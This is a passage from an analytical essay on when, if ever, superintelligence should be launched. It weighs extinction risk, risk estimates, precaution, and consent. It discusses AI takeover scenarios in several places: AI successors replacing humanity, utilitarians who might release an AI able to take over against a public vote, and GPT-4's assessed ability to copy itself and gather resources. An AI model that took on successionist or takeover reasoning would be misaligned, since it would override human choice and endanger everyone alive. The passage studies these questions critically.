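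Those figures assume that humanity will be safe once it survives the present dangers. A summary of *High Risk, Low Reward* points out that continuing risk makes later centuries less likely to happen, and therefore less valuable to protect. If a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction remained every year, humanity could expect to last another 1,000 years, so raising its chance of surviving the present dangers by one percentage point would add only 10 years on average. Bostrom's conclusion holds only if the yearly risk eventually falls almost to zero, perhaps because superintelligence protects people from other dangers.

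### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) gives the example of a third child whom Roberts could have had but never did. No one missed out on that child's life, so it is hard to see who could complain. According to Torres, the philosopher Jan Narveson likewise saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if humanity died out. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called such a choice "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Many people would find Narveson's conclusion easier to accept than Sidgwick's.

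The person-affecting view also keeps possible people from outweighing living ones. If possible people count and 10 trillion of their lives depend on every second, almost any sacrifice by today's 8 billion people looks justified.

Extinction caused by AI would still be a disaster on this view, because it would kill everyone alive. Torres, who broadly holds the view, thinks the deaths would be unimaginably terrible, and that people might suffer even more if they knew nobody would outlive them. Torres also quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks people who value something want it to last, and that singing, friendship and jokes would vanish with humanity. If so, people alive today have reasons of their own to want humanity to continue.

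The view runs into difficulty when a choice affects who will be born. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a case without this difficulty, in which a technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later it leaks and kills thousands of people. The same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, so the laziness was clearly worse for them.

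A decision about superintelligence would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. As Bostrom noted in 2003, different sperm would fertilise different eggs, and eventually the population would consist of entirely different people. Suppose that a hasty launch left the world of 2200 poor and dangerous, though life there was still worth living. A slower launch would have led to a much better world, but with different people in it. The hasty launch harmed nobody in 2200, because none of them would have existed without it. On a strict person-affecting view, there is therefore nothing wrong with what it did to them.

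Parfit thought it should make no moral difference that these would be different people. In a later talk, he said it had been a serious mistake to defend this view with impersonal principles, such as that more happiness is better, which many people reject. Someone can think people should leave a good world to whoever comes next without thinking they should create as many people as possible. The example of 2200 is a strong objection to ignoring future people's quality of life, but it gives much less support to Bostrom's argument about trillions of possible future people.

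### How much the answer changes

A model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom cites in his paper on timing, makes it possible to compare the two views. Suppose that only the survival of humanity matters. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, causes extinction, and assume that a successful launch removes this danger. Safety work reduces the risk p from a launch at a rate r, as before. If the launch happens after t years, humanity's chance of surviving both dangers is

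e^(−ht) · (1 − p)

Waiting slightly longer costs h(1 − p) per year, because humanity may not last until the launch, and gains rp, because the launch becomes safer. The two are equal when

p = h/(h + r)

With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. If h is 0.1 per cent, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent. In Bostrom's model for existing people, the threshold was about 19 per cent, or 6 per cent with the actual death rate. Bostrom does not make this comparison, which uses the same rate of safety progress in both formulas.

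| What counts | Yearly hazard while waiting | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| People now alive, actual death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Survival of humanity | 1% | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| Survival of humanity | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| Survival of humanity | 0.01% | 0.1% | 51 years | 59 years |

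The formulas are nearly identical. The main difference is that one uses the rate at which people die and the other uses h, the rate at which humanity might die out, which is probably much lower. Nobody knows h, and when it is small the threshold is almost proportional to it. But h would have to be about 2.5 per cent a year to bring the threshold up to 19 per cent, which would give humanity a life expectancy of only 40 years. If superintelligence removed only half of the other dangers, the threshold for an h of 0.1 per cent would be about 0.5 per cent instead of 0.9.

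Raising the starting risk from 20 to 50 per cent adds about nine years to the delay in every row. With h at 0.1 per cent, switching the focus from people now alive to the survival of humanity adds 18 years to the delay, even with the actual death rate. Among the factual questions, only the size of the other dangers and the speed of safety progress can matter as much as this switch.

The two views differ even more when progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's model favours launching at once, or after about 26 years if it uses the actual death rate. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 170 years, by which time everyone now alive would be dead.

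### When caring about the future favours more risk

In Jones's model, people who care more about the future should accept less risk of extinction if AI only makes them richer, but not if it also makes them live longer. He lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent in the case where AI makes everyone infinitely rich. With γ at 2 and no medical benefits, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent.

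This result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Without AI, the discount rate on future wellbeing, after allowing for births and deaths, is 0.55 per cent a year. Halving the death rate reduces it to 0.05 per cent, which makes a steady stream of wellbeing worth 11 times as much. A society would then break even at a ten-in-eleven chance of losing everything.

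Jones gives a second example to show that permanent growth is not essential. If the same number of people were born each year but lived twice as long, the population would eventually double, and a planner who did not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. But this example also assumes that births stay constant. If land or energy limited the population, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. Longer life would still be good for the people who got it, but on the impersonal view it would add little.

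Jones's model also includes only two options, adopting AI or never adopting it. People who hardly discount the future would lose very little by waiting a few decades, so they would do better to make AI safer first. His result is therefore a weak reason for anyone who cares about future generations to hurry.

### If AI systems carried on without people

An AI that killed everyone might build a civilisation of its own, and people disagree about whether the future would then be lost. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI that had replaced human beings. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive but disagree about whether that requires human beings to survive.

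Matthew Barnett, in *The standard case for delaying AI*, argues that *Astronomical Waste* does not straightforwardly apply to AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave the universe empty, but AI systems that took over might fill it with conscious beings whose lives were as valuable as human ones. Barnett thinks people who would still delay AI are relying on a preference for the human species. He agrees extinction would be terrible for everyone alive, but thinks they also have strong reasons to want AI's medical benefits soon unless the risk is high. He accepts that a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, could favour delay if AI systems were likely to lack consciousness or to suffer. But he thinks advocates of delay have given little evidence of this, and that AI civilisation could just as well turn out better than ours.

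If the successors' civilisation were worth, on average, a fraction s of a human one, the threshold in the survival formula would become h/((h + r)(1 − s)). With h at 0.1 per cent, the threshold would rise from 0.9 to only 1.9 per cent if the successors were worth half as much as people, and to about 9 per cent if they were worth 90 per cent as much. Barnett's argument therefore makes a large difference only if the successors would be almost as valuable as people, or more valuable, and the mere possibility that they would be is not enough.

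AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept the replacement of humanity. If AI systems could get more pleasure than people from the same resources, giving them everything would maximise total wellbeing. The essay cites a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom to give such systems 99.99 per cent of resources and people 0.01 per cent. People would still have plenty, since 0.01 per cent of the Virgo Supercluster is about a billion stars. The more serious objection is that nobody could guarantee the split, and a utilitarian forced to choose between AI systems and people would probably choose the AI systems. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in charge, some utilitarians might be tempted to release an AI that could take over.

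The evidence that developers think this way is thin. The essay relies partly on an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one person's judgement, not a survey. The essay also lists ties between company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but concedes that possibly none of the people it names want humanity to die out.

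In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion that attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, several people defend utilitarianism. One replies that a misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it had and would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even a utilitarian who wanted AI successors would first have to solve alignment. Another answers that a misaligned AI might still look after its own wellbeing. That is possible, but it gives a utilitarian little reason to gamble on an AI whose goals nobody chose. Another participant argues that people shouldn't reject impartiality just because they dislike its conclusions, since slave owners would also have disliked them.

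Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, a theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that the theory would give someone more reason to help a stranger who shared their favourite colour. But opponents of replacement do not need such a theory. *Why I am not a successionist* appeals to a preference for one's own kind, like people's preference for their families. On the person-affecting view, any AI takeover that kills people is also wrong, because no amount of happiness among the successors would compensate the dead.

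### Choosing without settling the question

Bostrom presents his calculations for existing people as only part of the answer. He planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it for future work "(which might never get done)". He adds that the best date "all things considered" would also depend on other important factors.

Someone unsure which view is right could give weight to both, but would need a way to compare them. If they added up lives, the impersonal view would nearly always win. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that each second of delay loses over a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people on Earth, so even a small chance that the impersonal view is correct would outweigh the lives of everyone alive today.

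It might be fairer to put both views on the same scale, so that a launch certain to succeed today is worth 1 on each. Suppose each view gets half the weight, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, h is 0.1 per cent, and people die at the actual rate. The best delay is then about 26 years, compared with 20 for people now alive and 38 for the survival of humanity. Judged by either view alone, a 26-year delay is only about 1 per cent worse than that view's best delay. Waiting the full 38 years would leave people now alive about 6 per cent worse off.

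The two views may not conflict over a decision about the next few years. With 10 per cent yearly safety progress and the actual death rate, both favour waiting while the risk is above 6 per cent, or above about 15 per cent if the calculation for existing people includes discounting and a doubled quality of life. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, they disagree once the risk falls below about 39 per cent in the simple model.

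## How to decide when the chance of disaster is unknown

A threshold of 6 or 39 per cent helps only someone who can tell whether the risk is above or below it. Nobody can measure the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, and informed people disagree about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 per cent, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

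### Where the estimates come from

Some figures come from surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Hadshar and the institute described the results. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a newer panel, surveyed in May and June 2026.

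Other figures are the personal judgements of people who work on AI. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
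| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | By 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, no date | About 50% |
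| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Yudkowsky | Catastrophe from AI, no date | Over 95% |

These people were estimating the chances of disasters of different sizes. The 2026 panel considered one that most of humanity could survive. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, but its threshold was lower still, and a million deaths or $100 billion of damage could count as a catastrophe.

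The wording of a question can affect people's estimates as much as the subject does. In the 2022 study, members of the public put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages. When the researchers asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Experts may be more consistent, but even Geoffrey Hinton has given figures from 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he told CNN anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

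Dividing the problem into steps can improve on a guess. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that leave people alive, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the others before it have failed, the total risk is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the total is about 66 per cent, and if each has almost a 99 per cent chance, it is 95 per cent.

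Yudkowsky and Soares are that confident of failure only if developers continue with present methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, argues that sufficiently aggressive policies could prevent the catastrophe. Irving reaches 50 per cent differently. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to express that several basic debates about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course, so he wants a pause now.

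### What the numbers can tell a decision maker

Müller and Spielkamp point out that these probabilities are opinions rather than measured frequencies. Past accuracy doesn't help much in choosing whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes on the 38 questions that had known answers, and found that the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

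However, forecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI did so in July 2025. This casts doubt on low estimates of extinction risk that relied on AI progressing slowly. But forecasters can underestimate what AI will be able to do without underestimating how likely it is to kill people.

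A low estimate can also depend on the very policy it seems to make unnecessary. Some members of the 2026 panel thought a huge death toll unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to impose protective rules. Citing their figures as a reason to impose no rules would be circular. Williams avoided this problem by stating what he assumed about regulation.

The estimates in the table mostly concern the future as a whole, including futures in which people never build superintelligence or make it safe first. The risk from launching a superintelligence today should therefore be higher. In Bostrom's model, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year and the actual death rate, waiting is better if the risk is above 6 per cent, so it is better on both Irving's and Hubinger's estimates. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent looks low enough to justify launching, but much of their optimism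 may have come from doubt that anyone would build such a system this century.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggests that people who do not know a probability should average over a range of values, perhaps from a poll of experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. A decision maker who found both groups equally credible would use about 10 per cent. One who used a figure below 1 per cent would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the sceptics were right.

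In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates objects that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more, because a few high values dominate the average. His best estimate is 1.6 per cent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Those figures are useful for deciding what to investigate. But someone who has to launch or wait today can't ignore a small chance that the risk is very high, which the average takes into account.

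### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

A decision also requires a limit on how much risk to accept. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2 per cent. He imagined that one of the answers would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude produced this November without a superintelligence. Others use the term more broadly, for the highest extinction risk someone would accept for AI's benefits.

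Many readers took the 2 per cent as a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was not, but he then forecast a roughly 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in humanity's extinction, and perhaps a higher chance that it would play a central part in saving it. He favoured continuing "with extreme caution". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his later piece on Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that name, he admitted that they had seen further ahead than he had and said the least he could do was update his views.

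Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases it is about 49 per cent, so extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2 per cent, the risk of each would have to be less than 0.06 per cent. Several companies release models, so each could keep to its own limit while the total risk far exceeded what any of them would accept.

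The risks may not be independent, though. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that present methods have a fatal flaw, and that the flaw would appear at the first release. Then 35 releases are no more dangerous than one. The real risk is probably somewhere between these two cases. Each safe release is some evidence that the method is sound, but the next model is more capable and may fail in ways the last one could not. Either way, it makes more sense to set a limit for AI development as a whole than for single products.

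### Maximising expected value

Some people would choose the option with the best average result. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons this way about safety research, saying that lowering the risk by 0.1 per cent would save over eight million lives on average.

The same arithmetic can favour haste. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, about as many as occur every 68 minutes. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, someone who counted only deaths would accept a one-in-a-million risk to get it an hour and a quarter sooner, or a 1 per cent risk to get it 16 months sooner. This reasoning also supports caution, because it would make them wait 16 months to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

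Expected-value calculations become hard to use when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. If those people count, a one-in-a-million risk of losing them means an average loss of 10 billion lives, more than the present population. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling space, turn even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ into trillions of lost lives. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, so taking these calculations literally would rule out almost any everyday action. The same reasoning could also favor launching a day early, since somebody could claim a tiny chance that doing so would save just as many future lives.

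Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff would avoid this, but people could then divide a large risk into many small ones and ignore each one. Twenty thousand separate risks of one in a million add up to almost 2 per cent. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. For AI, the problem mainly affects arguments that rely on very small risks or very large future populations. Someone who accepts Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate and cares only about people now alive relies on neither.

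### When the worst cases dominate the average

The economist Martin Weitzman studied decisions in which the worst outcomes are unlikely but nobody can say how unlikely. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he pointed out that limited data cannot rule out extreme warming. The probability may then fall only slowly as outcomes get worse, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

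Suppose a disaster ten times as large is one-fifth as likely. Each tenfold increase in size then adds twice as much to the average loss as the one before, so the average is infinite if size has no upper limit. If the larger disaster were only one-twentieth as likely, each increase would add half as much as the one before, and the average would stay finite.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that with a fat tail, and wellbeing that falls steeply enough as consumption approaches zero, people should give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst futures. He did not think societies should literally do this. Putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation avoids the result, but the right amount to spend then depends heavily on that value. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs very special assumptions, including that people would give up an unlimited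 amount to avoid a minute chance of ruin, when people plainly accept such a chance by driving to work.

The infinite loss does not arise for AI if we count only people now alive, because a catastrophe can kill at most 8 billion of them. Many experts also think extinction is too likely to be a tail event. But Weitzman's result is a good reason to distrust any cost-benefit study of AI that considers only moderate outcomes, since the extreme outcomes left out may account for most of the expected harm. Equally remote chances of vast wealth would not offset that harm if wellbeing has a ceiling, as it does in Jones's models when γ is above 1.

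### Precaution, and the cures it might delay

Precautionary principles let people act against a serious threat before they know its probability. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), starts from a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would be absurd in daily life, because almost anything can end in death. Gardiner therefore follows John Rawls and restricts it to cases where

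- people have no reliable probabilities,
- they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and
- the other options could end in disaster.

He adds that the disaster must be a realistic possibility.

Superintelligence fits most of these conditions. The estimates are unreliable, extinction is a disaster, and enough experts take it seriously for it to count as realistic. The condition about gains is doubtful. A healthy person of 30 might be content with the life they can expect, but someone with a fatal disease cares a great deal about a cure. Gardiner's principle therefore gives healthy people a strong reason to stop, but offers little guidance for people who are dying.

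In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because regulation creates risks too. Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps good ones from people who need them. Such a principle seems to be a clear guide only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Aaronson similarly argues that activists who made nuclear power slow and expensive to build increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels, and so helped bring about climate change.

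Sunstein's objection succeeds against a rule such as "do nothing that might cause many deaths". Launching superintelligence might cause many deaths, but so might delaying it while 62 million people die each year. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule against catastrophes, as long as people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers a way to decide which precautions survive the objection. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to defend it must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, people should prefer the one that sacrifices less. If the harm to avoid is extinction, a halt to superintelligence is consistent unless the halt could itself plausibly lead to extinction, for example because people lacked AI defences against an engineered pandemic. If a short halt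 and a long one would give the same protection, the short one is preferable because it sacrifices less. Missed cures still matter under this approach, but as a loss caused by the precaution rather than as a second catastrophe.

That choice needs a defence, since the deaths are real in both cases. The best defence is one that supporters of a halt already use, that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. This argument is much less convincing to people who won't live to the end of the delay.

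Precaution is also harder to justify without a specific account of how the harm would happen. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that we have a duty to be cautious because general intelligence may not help a species survive. Klotz points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already endanger themselves. But Klotz's examples are lineages that happened to last, and countless species without general intelligence have died out. The arguments about misaligned goals are a better basis for precaution.

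### Choosing for other people

Most people will accept some risks for themselves that they would not take with a stranger's life. The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that makes room for this. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. If a gamble has a probability p of the better result, its value is

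worst + r(p) · (best − worst)

where r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, this is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², a 90 per cent chance of success gets a weight of only 81 per cent. Unlike diminishing marginal utility, this does not assume that extra years of life are worth less than earlier ones.

Applying p² to Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching lowers the highest acceptable risk, but the size of the reduction varies widely. As before, people have 40 years left to live without a launch and none if a launch fails.

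| What a successful launch brings | Limit with expected value | Limit with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 83% |
| 1,400 years, with years discounted at 3% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 extra years | 33% | 18% |

This kind of risk aversion roughly halves the highest acceptable chance of disaster when the gain is modest. But if people really value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40, even a quite cautious person should accept an 83 per cent chance of disaster. Anyone who finds that absurd must be much more averse to risk than this, or doubt that the extra years are worth so much.

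In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. A company launching a superintelligence would be choosing for 8 billion people and could not know most of their attitudes. On Buchak's view, it should set a lower limit on the chance of disaster than its managers would set for themselves.

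Critics of her theory reply that it breaks a standard rule of rational choice, under which outcomes that two options share should not affect which is better. Another difficulty is practical: a launch exposes everyone, so a dying patient who would gladly take the risk cannot take it alone. Following the most cautious reasonable attitude protects people who fear the gamble but disadvantages those who want it.

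### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

Scientists have faced a possible risk to all life before. In the summer of 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, where Edward Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely.

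Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy released by burning nitrogen with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Even when they deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted very easily, the losses were greater at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called a safety factor, fell as low as about 1.6, but reaching the temperature where that happened would have required bombs far larger than any then planned.

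They concluded that a self-sustaining fire should not be expected, but recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse under such conditions, and the fire might have behaved in a way their calculation did not cover.

Häggström says that the Trinity test of July 1945 went ahead despite these remaining doubts. The doubts probably existed by then, but the written report is dated August 1946, so the people who approved the test must have relied on earlier calculations. They went ahead because the physicists considered ignition practically impossible and the government wanted the bomb for the war. Because the project was secret, hardly anyone outside it could object.

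In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that the physicist Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a chance, so the figure may not describe any real calculation. If Compton did have that limit, it was more than 6,000 times stricter than Aaronson's.

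Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that if an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the stated risk.

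Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which said the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and asked for more research. OpenAI released the model anyway. But the bomb physicists were in a much better position, because they knew exactly what would have to happen for the air to burn and could use pessimistic assumptions to check whether it would. AI developers have no comparable calculation of whether a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals, so they have no safety factor to report.

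### Who should have to prove what

Häggström demands that developers show the risk is small before deployment, much as drug companies already must. Developers know the most about their models, profit from them and choose when to release them, and they can wait for more evidence if the case for safety is weak. If critics had to prove danger instead, they would need access that companies can refuse, and they might not be able to prove conclusively that a superintelligence is dangerous until it caused a catastrophe.

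A pause can be justified even if AI is no likelier to cause extinction than to save the world. If each has a 2 per cent chance, and a year's delay would greatly reduce the chance of extinction without much affecting the chance of rescue, waiting is the better choice. Aaronson was unconvinced by a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that he could imagine the next model leading to everyone's death, but could just as easily imagine it saving the world, and didn't see why the first was obviously a thousand times likelier. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims disaster is nearly certain, but it doesn't rule out a pause on the odds above.

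People who dismiss the danger also need to justify their view. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that it is unreasonable to be confident that the risk is negligible, or to think people should ignore a risk that is not negligible, since nothing in principle prevents superintelligence and nobody can be sure it is more than a decade away. This supports research and some caution, but it does not establish how long a halt should last.

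Any burden of proof needs a standard that someone could meet. Nobody could prove that the risk was zero, and Compton's three in a million would be almost as hard to meet, because nobody can estimate AI risk that finely. A limit of 1 or 2 per cent for AI development as a whole is far looser than engineers accept for ordinary machinery, yet no developer can currently show that a superintelligence would meet it. Supporters of a halt should also have to justify the losses it would cause, and a 50-year halt needs a much stronger justification than a six-month one.

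## Whether anyone may accept this risk for others

Even if a developer showed that its superintelligence had only a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the other 8 billion people could still object that nobody had asked them. Häggström illustrates this objection with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström wrote this shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, and pointed out that Sam Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives a dangerous model would put at risk.

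Häggström admits that a good AI model would do far more than save people five minutes, though far more lives are at stake too. In his later reply to Bostrom's paper on timing, he complains that it contains "not a word about consent". Bostrom calculates what a launch would do for people on average, but even an excellent average may not entitle anyone to gamble with the lives of people who have not agreed to the risk.

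### Three launches with the same average

Jones equates a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 10 per cent of people. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the same reading of his own models, where the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. If the two are equivalent, the following three launches are equally good. Each kills 800 million people on average and gives every survivor 1,400 more years.

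| Launch | Each person's risk beforehand | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble | 10% | Everyone (10% chance) or nobody (90% chance) |
| Lottery | 10% | 800 million people, picked at random |
| List | 100% for 800 million people, none for the rest | The people on the list |

Few people would accept the list, and many would also reject the lottery. The shared gamble is the one AI developers might actually take. Philosophers have several theories of when one person may put another at risk, and they disagree about how these three cases differ.

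### Why informed consent does not scale

A doctor explains an operation and its risks, and the patient is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this practice replaced the idea that "doctor knows best" during the 20th century. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential for research on human subjects. The system works because a refusal normally affects only the patient's own treatment.

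Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, finds several obstacles to people consenting in this way to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. Nobody could ask everyone affected, some of them are not yet born, scientists could not properly inform people about effects they don't understand themselves, and people could not opt out of some schemes. Launching superintelligence would raise all these problems, and developers could not even tell people how large the risk was.

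The main difficulty is whether each person should have a veto. If one person in a million refused a launch, 8,000 people worldwide would refuse it. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone could veto risks from others, you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. The result would be "a society of stalemates". But without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent at all.

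Häggström accepts both halves of this dilemma. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which even he finds excessive, and he would settle for the approval of a solid majority. He may be conceding too much, because a veto limited to projects that might kill everyone would leave almost all ordinary activity alone, unlike a veto over cars and coal, which would paralyse society. The better objection to such a limited veto is that it would let one person deny a cure to everybody else, including people who will die without it.

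Wong also considers implied consent, which means inferring what people would accept from what they already do. Decker makes this kind of argument in saying that people accept risks to others whenever they drive to work. But drivers accept a tiny, familiar risk, and Wong doubts that a person's choices in one area of life reveal what they would accept in another. Using a chatbot to write emails, for example, does not amount to agreeing to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The method also gives experts a great deal of power, because they decide which risks count as similar.

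### Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

If killing someone violates their rights, taking a small chance of killing them might too. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance would have to be before it no longer did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why this is hard to answer. A right against even the smallest risk would forbid driving. A cutoff below which the right lapses would avoid this, but it looks arbitrary because people who believe in strict rights have no similar cutoff for small harms. They think that stealing even a pin violates a right.

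None of this helps a developer who wants to take the shared gamble, because hardly anyone would put the cutoff as high as 10 per cent. The difficulty of placing the cutoff matters more for very small risks, such as Compton's three in a million.

Nozick also discussed letting people impose some risks on others as long as they compensated anyone they hurt. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so a developer would have to pay in advance. At Jones's price of $100,000 a person for a 1 per cent risk of death, compensating Americans alone would cost about $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. A developer could instead offer everyone a share of the benefits, but that would be fair compensation only if people could refuse it.

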